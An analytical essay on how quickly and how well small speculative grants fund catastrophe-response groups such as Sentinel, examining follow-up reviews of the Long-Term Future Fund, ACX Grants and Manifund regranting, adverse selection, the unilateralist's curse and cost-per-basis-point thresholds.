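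A fund for global catastrophes would also have trouble getting practice. Start Network's members raise about 80 alerts a year, so they use the system regularly and learn which charities perform well. A catastrophe fund might go years without a real alert while still paying to vet its members. It could practise on smaller emergencies, but then it would need a rule for which ones to accept. The Start Fund hasn't found this easy even with familiar disasters, and a study by Humanitarian Outcomes recommended that it adopt a single definition of the "under the radar" crises it is meant for.

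The hardest problem is that auditors can check whether a team keeps proper accounts, but not whether it knows what to do about an engineered virus or a runaway AI system. Aid workers can compare a flood proposal with hundreds of earlier floods. Nobody has that experience with an unprecedented risk, so those choosing between proposals would have little more to go on than Becker did. Prior vetting would therefore help more with slow payment, which was Epidemic Forecasting's problem, than with choosing projects.

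### How much of the speed comes from grant size

The time these funds took to decide depended very little on the size of the grant. Fast Grants promised a decision within 48 hours for both $10,000 and $500,000. The Start Fund applied the same 72-hour timetable to international and local charities, though their average project budgets were £204,000 and £133,000 respectively in the sample that Fleischer and colleagues studied. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round for projects on humanity's long-term future, accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million and offered an answer within 14 days to anyone who opted in.

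The size of a grant could also affect how quickly the recipient works. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of US academics how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features would change their research. Larger and longer grants made them less concerned with speed, perhaps because scientists often race to secure the next grant. A team with little money might therefore work faster, or it might spend the time fundraising, as McKenzie did. Professors' answers about hypothetical grants are weak evidence for either.

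Grant size matters indirectly, because people delegate more readily when less money is at risk. The Start Fund sets a lower ceiling for middle-tier charities, which partly makes up for weaker assurance. For the same reason, a private donor can send $5,000 to a stranger after reading one page. But some donors give much larger sums just as readily when they trust the people involved, as those who gave Fast Grants more than $1 million did. Few organisations contributed to Fast Grants, and its founders suspected that the project seemed too odd for them.

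An organisation that funders already know should therefore gain almost no speed by asking for less. A team that formed last week does gain speed, because nobody has vetted it and only a small sum limits what a donor could lose. That advantage shrinks once somebody has checked the people and arranged a way to pay them. If a funder does this when there is no emergency and lets one person approve the grant, it can send $500,000 about as fast as $5,000.

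## What follow-up of small speculative grants has found

Deciding quickly is only useful if the grants turn out reasonably well, and few people have checked what small speculative grants achieved. One early attempt was Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, from 2021, two years before Sentinel began. Sempere looked for the results of 23 of the fund's grants, which totaled $803,650, an average of about $35,000.

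The fund's earliest grants had gone mostly to established organisations. By late 2018 a new team was making more grants, and more speculative ones, some of which drew scathing comments from readers. Sempere chose the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every recipient had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and two online forums for each project, then judged whether it had achieved the grant's stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something about as valuable.

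| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell somewhat short | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Sempere gives a success rate of "30 to 40%", which is closer to those grants' share of the money (about 40%) than to their share of the total number.

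The result depends heavily on six grants that Sempere found very little about. Without them, 11 of 17 grants succeeded, or 65%. If all six failed, the share stays at 48%, and if all six succeeded, it rises to 74%. Counting them all as failures would be too harsh, because when Sempere followed up on some grants with little visible output, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. With those included, the share could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

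Sempere made all these judgements alone and deliberately spent little time on each. He saw none of the applications and contacted few of the grantees. His rating of a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow ("as successful as expected") relied largely on the organiser's statement that the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself. Two years after making these ratings in 2021, he was asking for small speculative grants himself. That doesn't suggest he skewed the results, but he moved in the same circles as the people he was rating. A second reviewer would have shown how much the ratings depended on him.

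### Why the success rate doesn't settle the matter

One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. That is cheap, but nobody knows how many viewers became researchers or donors, so the rating measures his audience rather than any reduction in risk.

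The ratings also don't measure how much each success was worth. Suppose each of the 23 grants cost one unit. If eleven produce benefits worth twice their cost and the others produce nothing, the total benefit is 22 units, slightly less than the fund spent. If only one succeeds but is worth a hundred times its cost, the total is 100 units. A 4% success rate can therefore be far better than a 48% one, which is the idea behind hits-based giving. Sempere's results are compatible with either a very good set of grants or a poor one.

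Sempere found the share a little disappointing, though he thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. But one reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was being too cautious. Sempere replied that failures are encouraging only if safe projects are worth less than a mixture of failures and rare, enormous successes. Otherwise, repeated failures are just a sign of poor choices. He seems right, so a fund that appeals to hits-based giving should be able to name its hits and say roughly what they were worth.

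The fund's outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, listed some "great" grants in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, including those to Miles, the prediction-market site Manifold and SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. But she was judging her own fund and did not estimate what any of these grants was worth.

### ACX Grants after one and three years

Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme, which later supported Sentinel, has followed up on its grants more openly. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants, 40 from a round announced in late 2021 and 33 from one in early 2024. Most grantees reported in their own words, and Alexander added comments. He marked 17 entries (23%) as "no update" or "no response", 13 of them from the older round and 4 from the newer one. Some of his requests had gone to spam folders, though, and several of the projects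 without updates were visibly still running. Two recipients had returned the money.

Alexander didn't rate the grants on a scale, so his follow-up has no success rate to compare with Sempere's. It was often unclear what success would mean. One grant supported a campaign to bring approval voting, which lets voters support as many candidates as they like, to Seattle's primaries. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, and three councillors said they hoped neither would pass. The rival won narrowly. Alexander asked whether this made the grant a success, but he included the rival's victory in his closing list of grantees' accomplishments.

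Alexander judged the whole programme, which had cost about $3 million, by treating it as if it were an investor. Start-ups that began with its grants were worth roughly $50 million, and an early investor would typically own about 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups. If the other four fifths did equally well, they would add the equivalent of $10 million, for a total of $12.5 million. Alexander treats this only as a sanity check, which is sensible, because the $10 million depends on assuming that the charities did as well as the start-ups. The company valuations were also out of date, and much of their total came from one company.

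One of the grants closest to emergency response, to the open-source vaccine group RaDVaC, had a discouraging result. Alexander had the impression that the group made a good COVID vaccine, never overcame the regulatory, ethical and practical obstacles to using it, and mostly faded once the pandemic was less pressing. He thought he should have predicted this. He had often liked an idea but couldn't see how it would get beyond a promising intermediate step, and almost every time it didn't. This counts against response teams whose founders can't say what they would do in a crisis, as ALERT's founders mostly couldn't for AI or war.

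### Experience, credentials and speed

In Sempere's review, people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do performed significantly better. He suggested a model in which people start something for free, show they can do it, and get paid later. But many capable people can't afford months of unpaid work.

His own career fits the finding quite well. He had years of forecasting experience when he started Sentinel but less experience in emergency response, and only Sentinel's forecasting has grown. Very few people have responded to a global catastrophe, so a new team may only be able to get experience from drills or smaller emergencies.

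Alexander also found that applicants with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. This disappointed him, partly because conventional applicants can often find money elsewhere, so a small grant makes less difference to them. Innovate Animal Ag, one of his best grantees, had a founder from Yale and Google and already had money from Open Philanthropy, though it still seemed to need more. Manifold was an exception, a scrappy start-up that began with $20,000 from ACX Grants and became one of the programme's biggest successes.

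The best grantees were also unusually fast. Manifold's team once built something Alexander had asked for before some of the other teams he had contacted replied. A donor can check how quickly an emergency team responds without extra work, although answering a funder quickly is much easier than acting well in a crisis.

Lobbying groups impressed him most, but he was wary of this result because lobbyists are good at describing their own success. Some other grantmakers had told him that a lobbying group they had funded looked excellent but might be doing net harm by taking attention from better groups. The same worry has come up about ALERT and Sentinel.

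### Projects that other funders have turned down

Rejected projects build up among those still seeking money, and this adverse selection can be severe. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are good. An informed funder examines all 100 and supports 16 of the good ones, along with 16 bad ones it has misjudged. Only 4 of the remaining 68 projects, or about 6%, are good. The next donor, choosing by written application alone, faces much worse odds than the original 20%.

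In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) described anonymised cases from his work as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Other funders later supported many of these projects. One academic presented their research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common there. Some applicants had produced mediocre results with an earlier grant, possibly the most frequent problem on his list. Others had produced nothing and never explained why. In another case, a different funder warned that it seriously doubted a project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could be harmful.

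Several donors said they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would approve it and they could pay sooner. The fund had already rejected some of those projects. This is perhaps the most relevant case for small donors.

But funders also turn away good projects for reasons mostly unrelated to quality. If the informed funder in the example has time to examine only 25 of the 100 projects, about 17% of those left over are good, only slightly below the original 20%. So the danger depends on how many projects a competent funder has assessed.

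There is some evidence that many good projects never get a full assessment. In its 2025 round, ACX Grants funded 42 of 654 applicants, or about 6%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), many of the others had great ideas that the programme turned down because it couldn't examine them in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest, or ran out of money. Of the 39 grants listed with amounts, 20 were below $50,000, and the average was about $42,000.

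A project can also be too small for a large funder. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024), by Linch, says that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so people who needed less had to look elsewhere. The start-up investor Y Combinator had rejected Manifold before ACX Grants supported it. Linch also describes a mistake of his own. While he was still looking into minor concerns about an applicant, another funder paid, apparently without the same checks, and as far as he could later tell, none of his concerns came true.

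Donors could ask applicants which other funders have turned them down, and then ask those funders why. Austin Chen of Manifund commented under Linch's examples that this is worth doing for grants above about $50,000 but takes too much time for smaller ones. Manifund had consulted other funders on two of its first 20 or so grants. Chen compared this kind of giving to early-stage investing, where missing one enormous success is worse than backing 99 failures.

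Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor can lose only the money, whereas a bad grant can do damage. Chen answered with two made-up sets of 100 projects:

| Successes | Harmful projects | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | +600 |
| 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | −1,000 |

The remaining projects are worth about nothing in either case. Careful screening matters much more when the harmful projects are as bad as the best ones are good. Chen suspects this is unusual, and for most research grants he is probably right. It is less clear for emergency teams, because one false alarm could do great harm. If a team plans to issue public warnings, emailing an earlier funder seems worth a short delay, even for grants below $50,000.

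### Whether to publish failures

Later donors could more easily avoid bad projects if earlier funders published their results. Sempere wrote an assessment of every grant he rated and showed the assessments to some of the fund's managers, who found them at least somewhat useful, but he did not publish them. He thought that most people whose projects failed had taken a sensible risk in good faith, and that a public verdict could upset them or lead others to treat them badly. He also knew that his assessments were fairly speculative and that a wrong one could do disproportionate harm to the person it was about.

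These are good reasons for secrecy, but donors can't see what Sempere counted as a failure, so they can't check whether he was too generous or compare the fund with another one. He published only two assessments, of Miles and the Moscow centre, and both were favourable. One grantee offered to let him publish another, but relying on volunteers would make the published record look too good, because people whose projects failed have the least reason to come forward.

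Linch gave similar reasons for not publishing rejections. He added that other funders might copy a published judgement without thinking, and that good applicants might decide not to apply. He preferred funders to share some concerns privately. A commenter, Yellow, objected that the same problems arise in private, where one acquaintance's weak opinion could spread among funders without the applicant ever getting to answer it. Yellow thought funders should account for their own decisions by publicly reporting what their larger grants achieved, but should give individuals another chance after one failed small grant.

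*The Grant Decision Boundary*, from the Long-Term Future Fund, describes fictionalised versions of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. It let donors see roughly what extra money would buy without exposing any real applicant. But it doesn't help anyone learn which grants worked, because it only covers the funding decisions.

Alexander named most of his grantees, including some whose projects had failed, and let others keep details private. His next round still attracted 654 applications, though the openness may have deterred some good applicants. His approach suits emergency groups better than secrecy does. A researcher whose six-month project failed can fairly ask for privacy, but a team that wants the public to act on its warnings should expect people to examine its record. A funder could agree with the team in advance to publish a short assessment after a year, together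 with the team's reply.

The Long-Term Future Fund became less open as it grew. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports on grants and let some grants stay off the public record. She thought making more good grants mattered more than informing the public, and that privacy gave the fund access to better opportunities. A former manager who commented on her account was less comfortable and had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

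The 23 grants Sempere reviewed are less than 3% of the more than 820 that the fund eventually made. No comparable review of its later rounds seems to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether its choices got better or worse as it expanded.

### Outside evaluations

Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it. As part of the same project, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) compared the Long-Term Future Fund with Longview Philanthropy's public fund. The Long-Term Future Fund spent less time on each grant and had more room to improve its procedures, but it was more likely to fund projects that nobody else would support. Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either fund for the next dollar donated.

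Townsend's comparison is only a rough guide. Giving What We Can had started Longview's fund, as he acknowledged, and its researchers spent about ten working days on average on each organisation. That is enough time to examine how a fund makes decisions, but not to establish what hundreds of small grants achieved.

Both funds are now closing. Giving What We Can approached eight potential subjects for evaluation in 2026, and only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was available and ready, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. The new fund will have to build its own reputation, because it has a different team and *Closing the LTFF* attributes the old fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people.

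No one appears to have independently evaluated ACX Grants. After the follow-up, Alexander planned to show the results to his funders, including experienced investors, and ask whether they thought the money had been well spent. He expects to open another round in late 2026 or early 2027. If he asks the 2025 grantees for updates after a year, as he did with the first two groups, Sentinel's update will be due at about the same time.

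## Manifund, where individual experts recommend small grants

Manifund publishes the amount of each regrant and the name of the person who chose it, so outsiders can check its record more easily than the Long-Term Future Fund's. In support of early grants, it claims that one research group it backed in 2023 has by itself justified its entire regranting budget. Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI research, though, and regrantors have given very little to emergency-response groups.

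### From recommendation to payment

Manifund described a short process when it launched the programme in 2023. A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity and divides it among regrantors. A regrantor finds a project, usually talks to the person behind it, and publishes a reason for funding it. Regrantors can also choose to fund proposals posted on the site. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. If it passes, they credit the money to the recipient's Manifund account for withdrawal.

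Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, and by 2025 it could pay within a week of the recommendation when necessary. It can veto any grant, but it tells applicants that it defers strongly to regrantors. Regrantors may even fund their own projects, though the staff look harder at those. In practice, a single regrantor judges whether a project deserves the money, and the staff check that Manifund may lawfully pay.

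Manifund is fast partly because it handles the paperwork for everyone. It provides fiscal sponsorship, gets the grant agreement signed and sends the money, according to its invitation to donors who want to regrant their own money. Scott Alexander paid out the first ACX Grants himself, decided that "sending money is terrible", and left later payments to Manifund.

### Where the $5.1 million went

By July 2026, 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund. That averages about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project, but half of the 146 grants in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026 were for $6,000 or less. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 43% of the money. The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how the world might handle superintelligent AI. It got $365,000 from five regrantors.

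Judging by their titles, none of the 146 grants went to an emergency-response group. The word "emergency" appears once, in a $500 grant for conference travel. The clearest earlier case is Joel Becker's support for what became Sentinel. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker puts that support at $8,000, more than the $5,000 he first offered. He also gave $1,500 for an explainer about CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. Sentinel's two appeals on Manifund raised about $52,000. Even if all of that had come from regrantors, it would be only 1% of their total.

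One reason is that the programme now raises money specifically for AI safety and chooses most of its regrantors accordingly. Becker suggests another reason. He had a budget of $50,000 and didn't hear about chances to help a great person start a great organisation, because those cost more than he had. A regrantor could pay for a pilot like Sempere's, but not for the full-time leader and alert system that would have to follow.

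Gavin Leech, who helped found ALERT, was a regrantor in the 2025 cycle. He gave $97,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, and apparently nothing to emergency response. He may have wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, since he had joined Sentinel's response team, or nobody may have asked him for a grant. But he knew this field as well as anyone, which makes it harder to believe that more regrantors would be enough to revive it.

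### The successes Manifund names

In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund (2026) argues that a few successes can prove the value of a programme that bets on rare hits. It names these:

| Project | Regrants | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Long, research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | He founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| Neuronpedia, and the researcher Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000 | They built tools for studying the inner workings of AI models |
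| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | It grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
| Timaeus, an AI safety research group | $143,000 | It merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
| WMDP, a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000 | It became a standard test for methods of making models forget such knowledge |
| Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming | $335,000 | It grew from eight people to about forty |

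Grants to projects that received less than $50,000 total $72,700, or 1.4% of everything the regrantors have given. The money most clearly made a difference to these projects. Long wasn't sure whether he should ask an AI company for the desk and model access he needed. Becker prompted him to apply for funding and paid for five weeks of research, time Long would otherwise have spent looking for a job. ChinaTalk had been running on $35,000 a year, and Becker thought philanthropists were afraid to fund anything about China. Apollo, by contrast, already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund concedes that this makes it a less exciting example.

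These are good outcomes for the organisations. It is much harder to know whether any of them has made a catastrophe less likely, and Manifund doesn't try to estimate this. Manifund also chose the list in hindsight, partly by asking an AI model to rank its past grants.

### Did one grant pay for all the others?

Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave it its first research money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later that year. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving had made its largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund (2026) then worked out what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a company:

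Timaeus's part of the new grant = 20% × $160 million = $32 million

return = $32 million ÷ $599,700 raised in 2023 = 53 times

value of the regrants = 53 × $143,000 = $7.6 million

Manifund's whole regranting budget up to then was $5.2 million, so on this view a single project more than repaid it.

The 20% is a guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but Manifund chose a figure below 50% to be cautious. At 50%, the return would be 133 times. If the right share is below about 14%, the Timaeus regrants no longer cover the budget.

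Manifund also assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year, but it didn't account for how each sale would shrink the first investors' stake. If Timaeus had sold 10% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 73% of their original stake, and their return would be 39 times their investment. If it had sold 20% a year, the return would be 27 times and the regrants would be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the budget.

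Even if the arithmetic is right, the $32 million is money that Resolution will spend, and nobody knows yet what good it will do. A company eventually runs out of money if customers don't want what it sells, but a nonprofit can keep going for as long as it has a compelling story for donors, as *What I didn’t expect about being a funder* points out. Coefficient's grant strongly suggests that its staff rate the team highly, but Manifund defends regranting partly because it reaches projects that Coefficient would miss. If regrants are judged by how much large funders later give, a project they never support counts for nothing, however well it does.

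The calculation doesn't account for speed either. Manifund treated all the donations of 2023 as one funding round, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later $455,000 gets the same figure of 53 times as the regrants that came first. Richardson (2025) makes a more modest and more convincing case in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, written soon after he joined Manifund's staff. He thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway, and that the regrants let it start several months sooner and with more security. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, agrees that it started months sooner and is fairly sure that the public endorsement helped him win later grants.

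Timaeus was chosen for the calculation because it succeeded. Comparing its return with the entire budget partly corrects for this selection, since the calculation would still hold if the other 200 projects were all worthless. But some other programmes made similar bets in 2023 without a comparable success, and they are unlikely to publish such a calculation.

An emergency team would have a harder time producing such a return. A research group can publish papers in its first year and show them to a foundation, but a response team may have to wait years for a crisis.

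### A newcomer's first $100,000 and a foundation's last

Manifund argues more broadly that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Newcomers start with the best projects they know, while a professional has already funded the obvious ones and is choosing from what remains. Since everyone's contacts and expertise are limited, twenty people will also notice things that one person can't.

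This compares one person's best grants with another's worst, but that is roughly the right comparison for a donor deciding where to add money. However, regrantors also reach their weaker options quickly. Becker expects each regrantor's returns to fall faster than a central fund's, because one person comes across few projects and the early choices look unusually strong. Marius Hobbhahn, another regrantor, gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, while noting that this wasn't the kind of project he had meant to support.

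Becker also overestimated how much his large professional network would help him find good projects. Only one of his eight grants came from asking people he knew for recommendations, and one more came from private knowledge. He still stands by most of the grants, several of which went to people whom other funders found hard to support. His experience suggests giving many people a small budget each before giving anyone a large one. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 would give budgets of $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others.

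More regrantors will find more projects only if they know different people. At the launch in 2023, a commenter, Gideon, complained that the first group seemed to have nobody from Africa or Latin America and little representation from Asia. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America but that this had basically no effect on what he funded, which tends to support the complaint. The problem hasn't gone away. Manifund's (2026) list of people it would like as regrantors has a category for those with unusual networks, but it contains only one name. Another category is for founders whom Manifund funded early, including Hoogland and Long.

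A second argument for part-time grantmakers is that the professionals can't keep up. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He has helped allocate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in four rounds. In the 2026 round, he and the other recommenders had more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer and still felt he had far too little time. He thinks the new donors, left to themselves, will mostly choose safe projects and bureaucratic funds, fall for some predators, and miss small or strange opportunities.

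Regrantors would do some of the work. Manifund would like each of them to spend at least five hours a month on it. If the 13 regrantors in the 2025 cycle did that, they had between six and seven hours per grant.

But Manifund and Zvi disagree about whether the shortage is of good projects or of money. Manifund says there is a lack of good projects, so donors need scouts who will start new ones. Zvi found the opportunities in 2026 much better than before and would have been happy for his choices to get vastly more money. He may well be right about AI safety as a whole, but Manifund's view seems to fit emergency response better, because a donor who wants to support it has hardly any groups to choose from.

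### What the public can check

Manifund's ledger shows the regrantor's reason for 19 of the 25 regrantor contributions to the eight projects that received the most in the 2025 cycle. The other six contributions, which ranged from $50 to $30,000, have no reason listed. Some comments also disclose a connection to the grantee. Lauren Mangla, for example, mentioned that her employer was working with the organisation she was funding.

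Manifund has had to defend awkward decisions in its open comments. In 2023 an anonymous commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, who was married to Manifund's founder Austin Chen, had a $50,000 budget and no grantmaking record. Chen answered that she was building the website and needed to use it as a regrantor would. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody else would have hired her to make grants, but said that making them had already helped her improve the site. Other commenters thought $10,000 would have been enough for that, and several found the attack on her hurtful. Her budget did not change. She later became one of the first four backers of Timaeus, following a recommendation by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had mentored Hoogland.

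A larger conflict of interest came up when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his regranting budget to one of the center's own projects. Richardson listed the grant among three that were a poor fit for the programme. He liked the project, but thought that donors who wanted to support the center could do so directly. Hendrycks disputed this and pointed to his earlier grant for the WMDP test, which he said was similar and had had more time to prove itself. Manifund now counts WMDP as a success, so a grant can be good despite a conflict of interest, but the conflict still removes the independent judgement that donors to a regranting programme are paying for.

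Much less is public about whether grantees report back. Long filed a final report, in which he called his grant "absolutely clutch". Sempere posted updates on Sentinel and offered some people a private weekly email with more. Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research came out as planned, but without the glossy version for policymakers he had hoped to add. The spare money went towards the next edition. Becker's $2,500 for a forecasting news site was still unclaimed when he wrote about it.

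These examples come mostly from people who chose to write about their grants, so they may be better than average. The ledger lists each grant's date, regrantor, project and amount, but not its results. Adding a column for the latest progress report would be easy and would let donors see how many of the 201 projects have sent one.

### When one approval is enough

People can object to a grant once it is published, but often one regrantor has already decided by then. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone, arises even when everybody means well.

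Suppose a harmful project applies to ten funders, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the project has a 65% chance of getting money. With 22 funders, the number of regrantors Manifund has had, the chance is 90%.

These figures assume that every funder considers the project and that their mistakes are independent. But most regrantors never look at most projects, and they often follow each other, as Weinberg and another regrantor followed Hubinger on Timaeus. If all ten funders made the same mistakes, the chance would be back to 10%. The true risk is probably in between. It also depends on the project's cost, because one regrantor can pay for a website that spreads a false alarm, but not for a year of a full response team.

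The obvious remedy is to require more than one approval, but that also blocks good projects. Suppose each of the ten funders has a 30% chance of approving a good one:

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 97% |
| Two | 26% | 85% |
| Six | Less than 0.1% | 5% |

Requiring a second approval removes more than half of the risk but also blocks about an eighth of the good projects. Requiring a majority vote blocks almost all projects.

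A second approval may take a few days, and full review by a foundation can take months. Telling other funders about a plan is quicker, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects its speculators to do so, but those funders can't stop a grant. A reviewer with a veto and a 24-hour deadline would add one day. If that reviewer caught half of all harmful projects, the 65% would fall to about 33%. *Lightcone Commons* doesn't let one funder block another's grant, but each funder can choose to review urgent grants made from its own money, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out at once.

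Chen has said he leans towards speed for grants below about $20,000. That seems fine for travel or a research project, but not for a team that intends to alarm the public.

One Manifund grant may be an example of the curse. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of advanced AI. Richardson worried that such tests help companies train more capable systems, and so make a global catastrophe more likely. Nobody knows whether he is right, and Aschenbrenner may have had good answers. But the grant needed only one person's approval, and other regrantors could not properly judge the risk because the details were confidential.

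Some people think the unilateralist's curse is overrated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of discouraging people from acting alone. VaccinateCA would be evidence for the critics' view.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that a sensible funder knows their approval matters only if everyone else has refused. Nine refusals are evidence against a project, so the tenth funder should demand better reasons than if they were the first to see it. Funders who think this way will make fewer mistakes, though according to the paper a majority vote can still do far better. Regrantors can only reason this way if they know about the refusals, which is another reason to ask applicants which funders have turned them down.

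### When nobody wants to pay first

Funders can also make the opposite mistake, when they all like a project but each waits for another to pay. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) describes foundations that refuse to be the first to fund a group and might join only after another has formally committed. Manifund calls this "funder chicken", and its regrantors do it too. Chen remembers that they all thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but it wasn't clear whose budget the money should come from.

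The waiting can be quite rational. Suppose a $50,000 grant would do $80,000 worth of good, and each funder could do $50,000 worth of good with the same money elsewhere. Each funder wants the project to happen but would rather someone else paid. If two funders decide without consulting each other and both follow the same strategy, the stable outcome is that each pays with a probability of 37.5%. The project then gets nothing 39% of the time. With ten funders, each is less likely to pay, and the project gets nothing 59% of the time. So having many funders can leave a popular project unfunded, even though it helps a doubtful project find a single enthusiast.

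One remedy is for later funders to repay the first. A commenter on Manifund's Timaeus calculation gave an example in which a small funder pays $50,000 immediately, and a large one later awards the project $500,000 and sends $50,000 of that back to the small funder. At present, the small funder has a reason to avoid any project that Coefficient will probably support. With repayment, it would look for those projects, because it could use the same money again.

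Two systems already work roughly like this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round subtracts any speculation grant from the money it recommends for a project, and replenishes the speculator's budget. In *Lightcone Commons*, if someone with a budget for urgent grants gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into that person's budget. The budget doesn't grow automatically, but the platform encourages funders to increase the budgets of people who choose well and to repay part of a grant that almost qualified. The platform's first recommendations are due around 22 October 2026, so this part is untested.

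The early donor's expected cost depends on how likely the next funder is to repay the grant. If a $50,000 grant has a 60% chance of full repayment, its expected cost is $20,000. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $45,000, and the donor has little more reason to act early than without repayment. Repayment can work for a group of this kind, as it did for Sentinel when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2024 covered its earlier speculation grant. But Sentinel had a weekly brief to show by then. A new response team would come up for review about three months after its first grant, probably with nothing to show except a drill.

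## Calculating whether a grant under $50,000 is worth making

Sentinel's founders, rai and NunoSempere, estimated in November 2025 that the group would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 3.5 basis points (0.035 percentage points) if donors met its whole budget, with a range of 0.4 to 11 basis points. They also estimated a reduction of 0.27 to 7.2 basis points per million dollars, so one basis point would cost between about $140,000 and $3.7 million.

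If the estimate is right, the cost would be extremely low. A donor with $50,000 needs to know how far to trust the estimate and whether it applies to a grant that funds such a small part of the budget.

### What a basis point should cost

The founders compare their estimate with a threshold. They divide all the money available for preventing existential catastrophes by all the risk. With $20 billion and a risk of 10%, or 1,000 basis points, this gives:

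threshold = $20 billion ÷ 1,000 = $20 million per basis point

If every project reduced risk at this price or less, donors could eliminate the risk by spending the whole $20 billion. Sentinel's estimated price is roughly 5 to 140 times lower.

Sempere had already worked out a stricter threshold for SoGive, a charity evaluator. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) assumes total funding of $3 billion to $15 billion and an existential risk of 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The resulting threshold averages $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. Sentinel is still cheaper than the average by a factor of 1.5 to 39, but its most pessimistic cost estimate, $3.7 million per basis point, is well above the bottom of that range.

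The funding figure is a few years old, and he based it mainly on Open Philanthropy having around $10 billion. If employees of AI companies give as much as Zvi expects, the total could be far larger. Doubling the money doubles the threshold, so a project that was too expensive can become acceptable even if the project itself hasn't improved.

Both thresholds are averages, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar can buy. Sempere explains the difference with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in health and productivity, but he had no reason to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, if another group can avert a basis point for $1 million, paying Sentinel $3.7 million to avert one is a mistake, even though that price is below both thresholds.

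His other benchmarks are much less demanding:

| Benchmark | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Sentinel, by its founders' estimate | $140,000 to $3.7 million |
| Sempere's threshold for SoGive | $5.4 million |
| The threshold in Sentinel's appeal | $20 million |
| Technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million |
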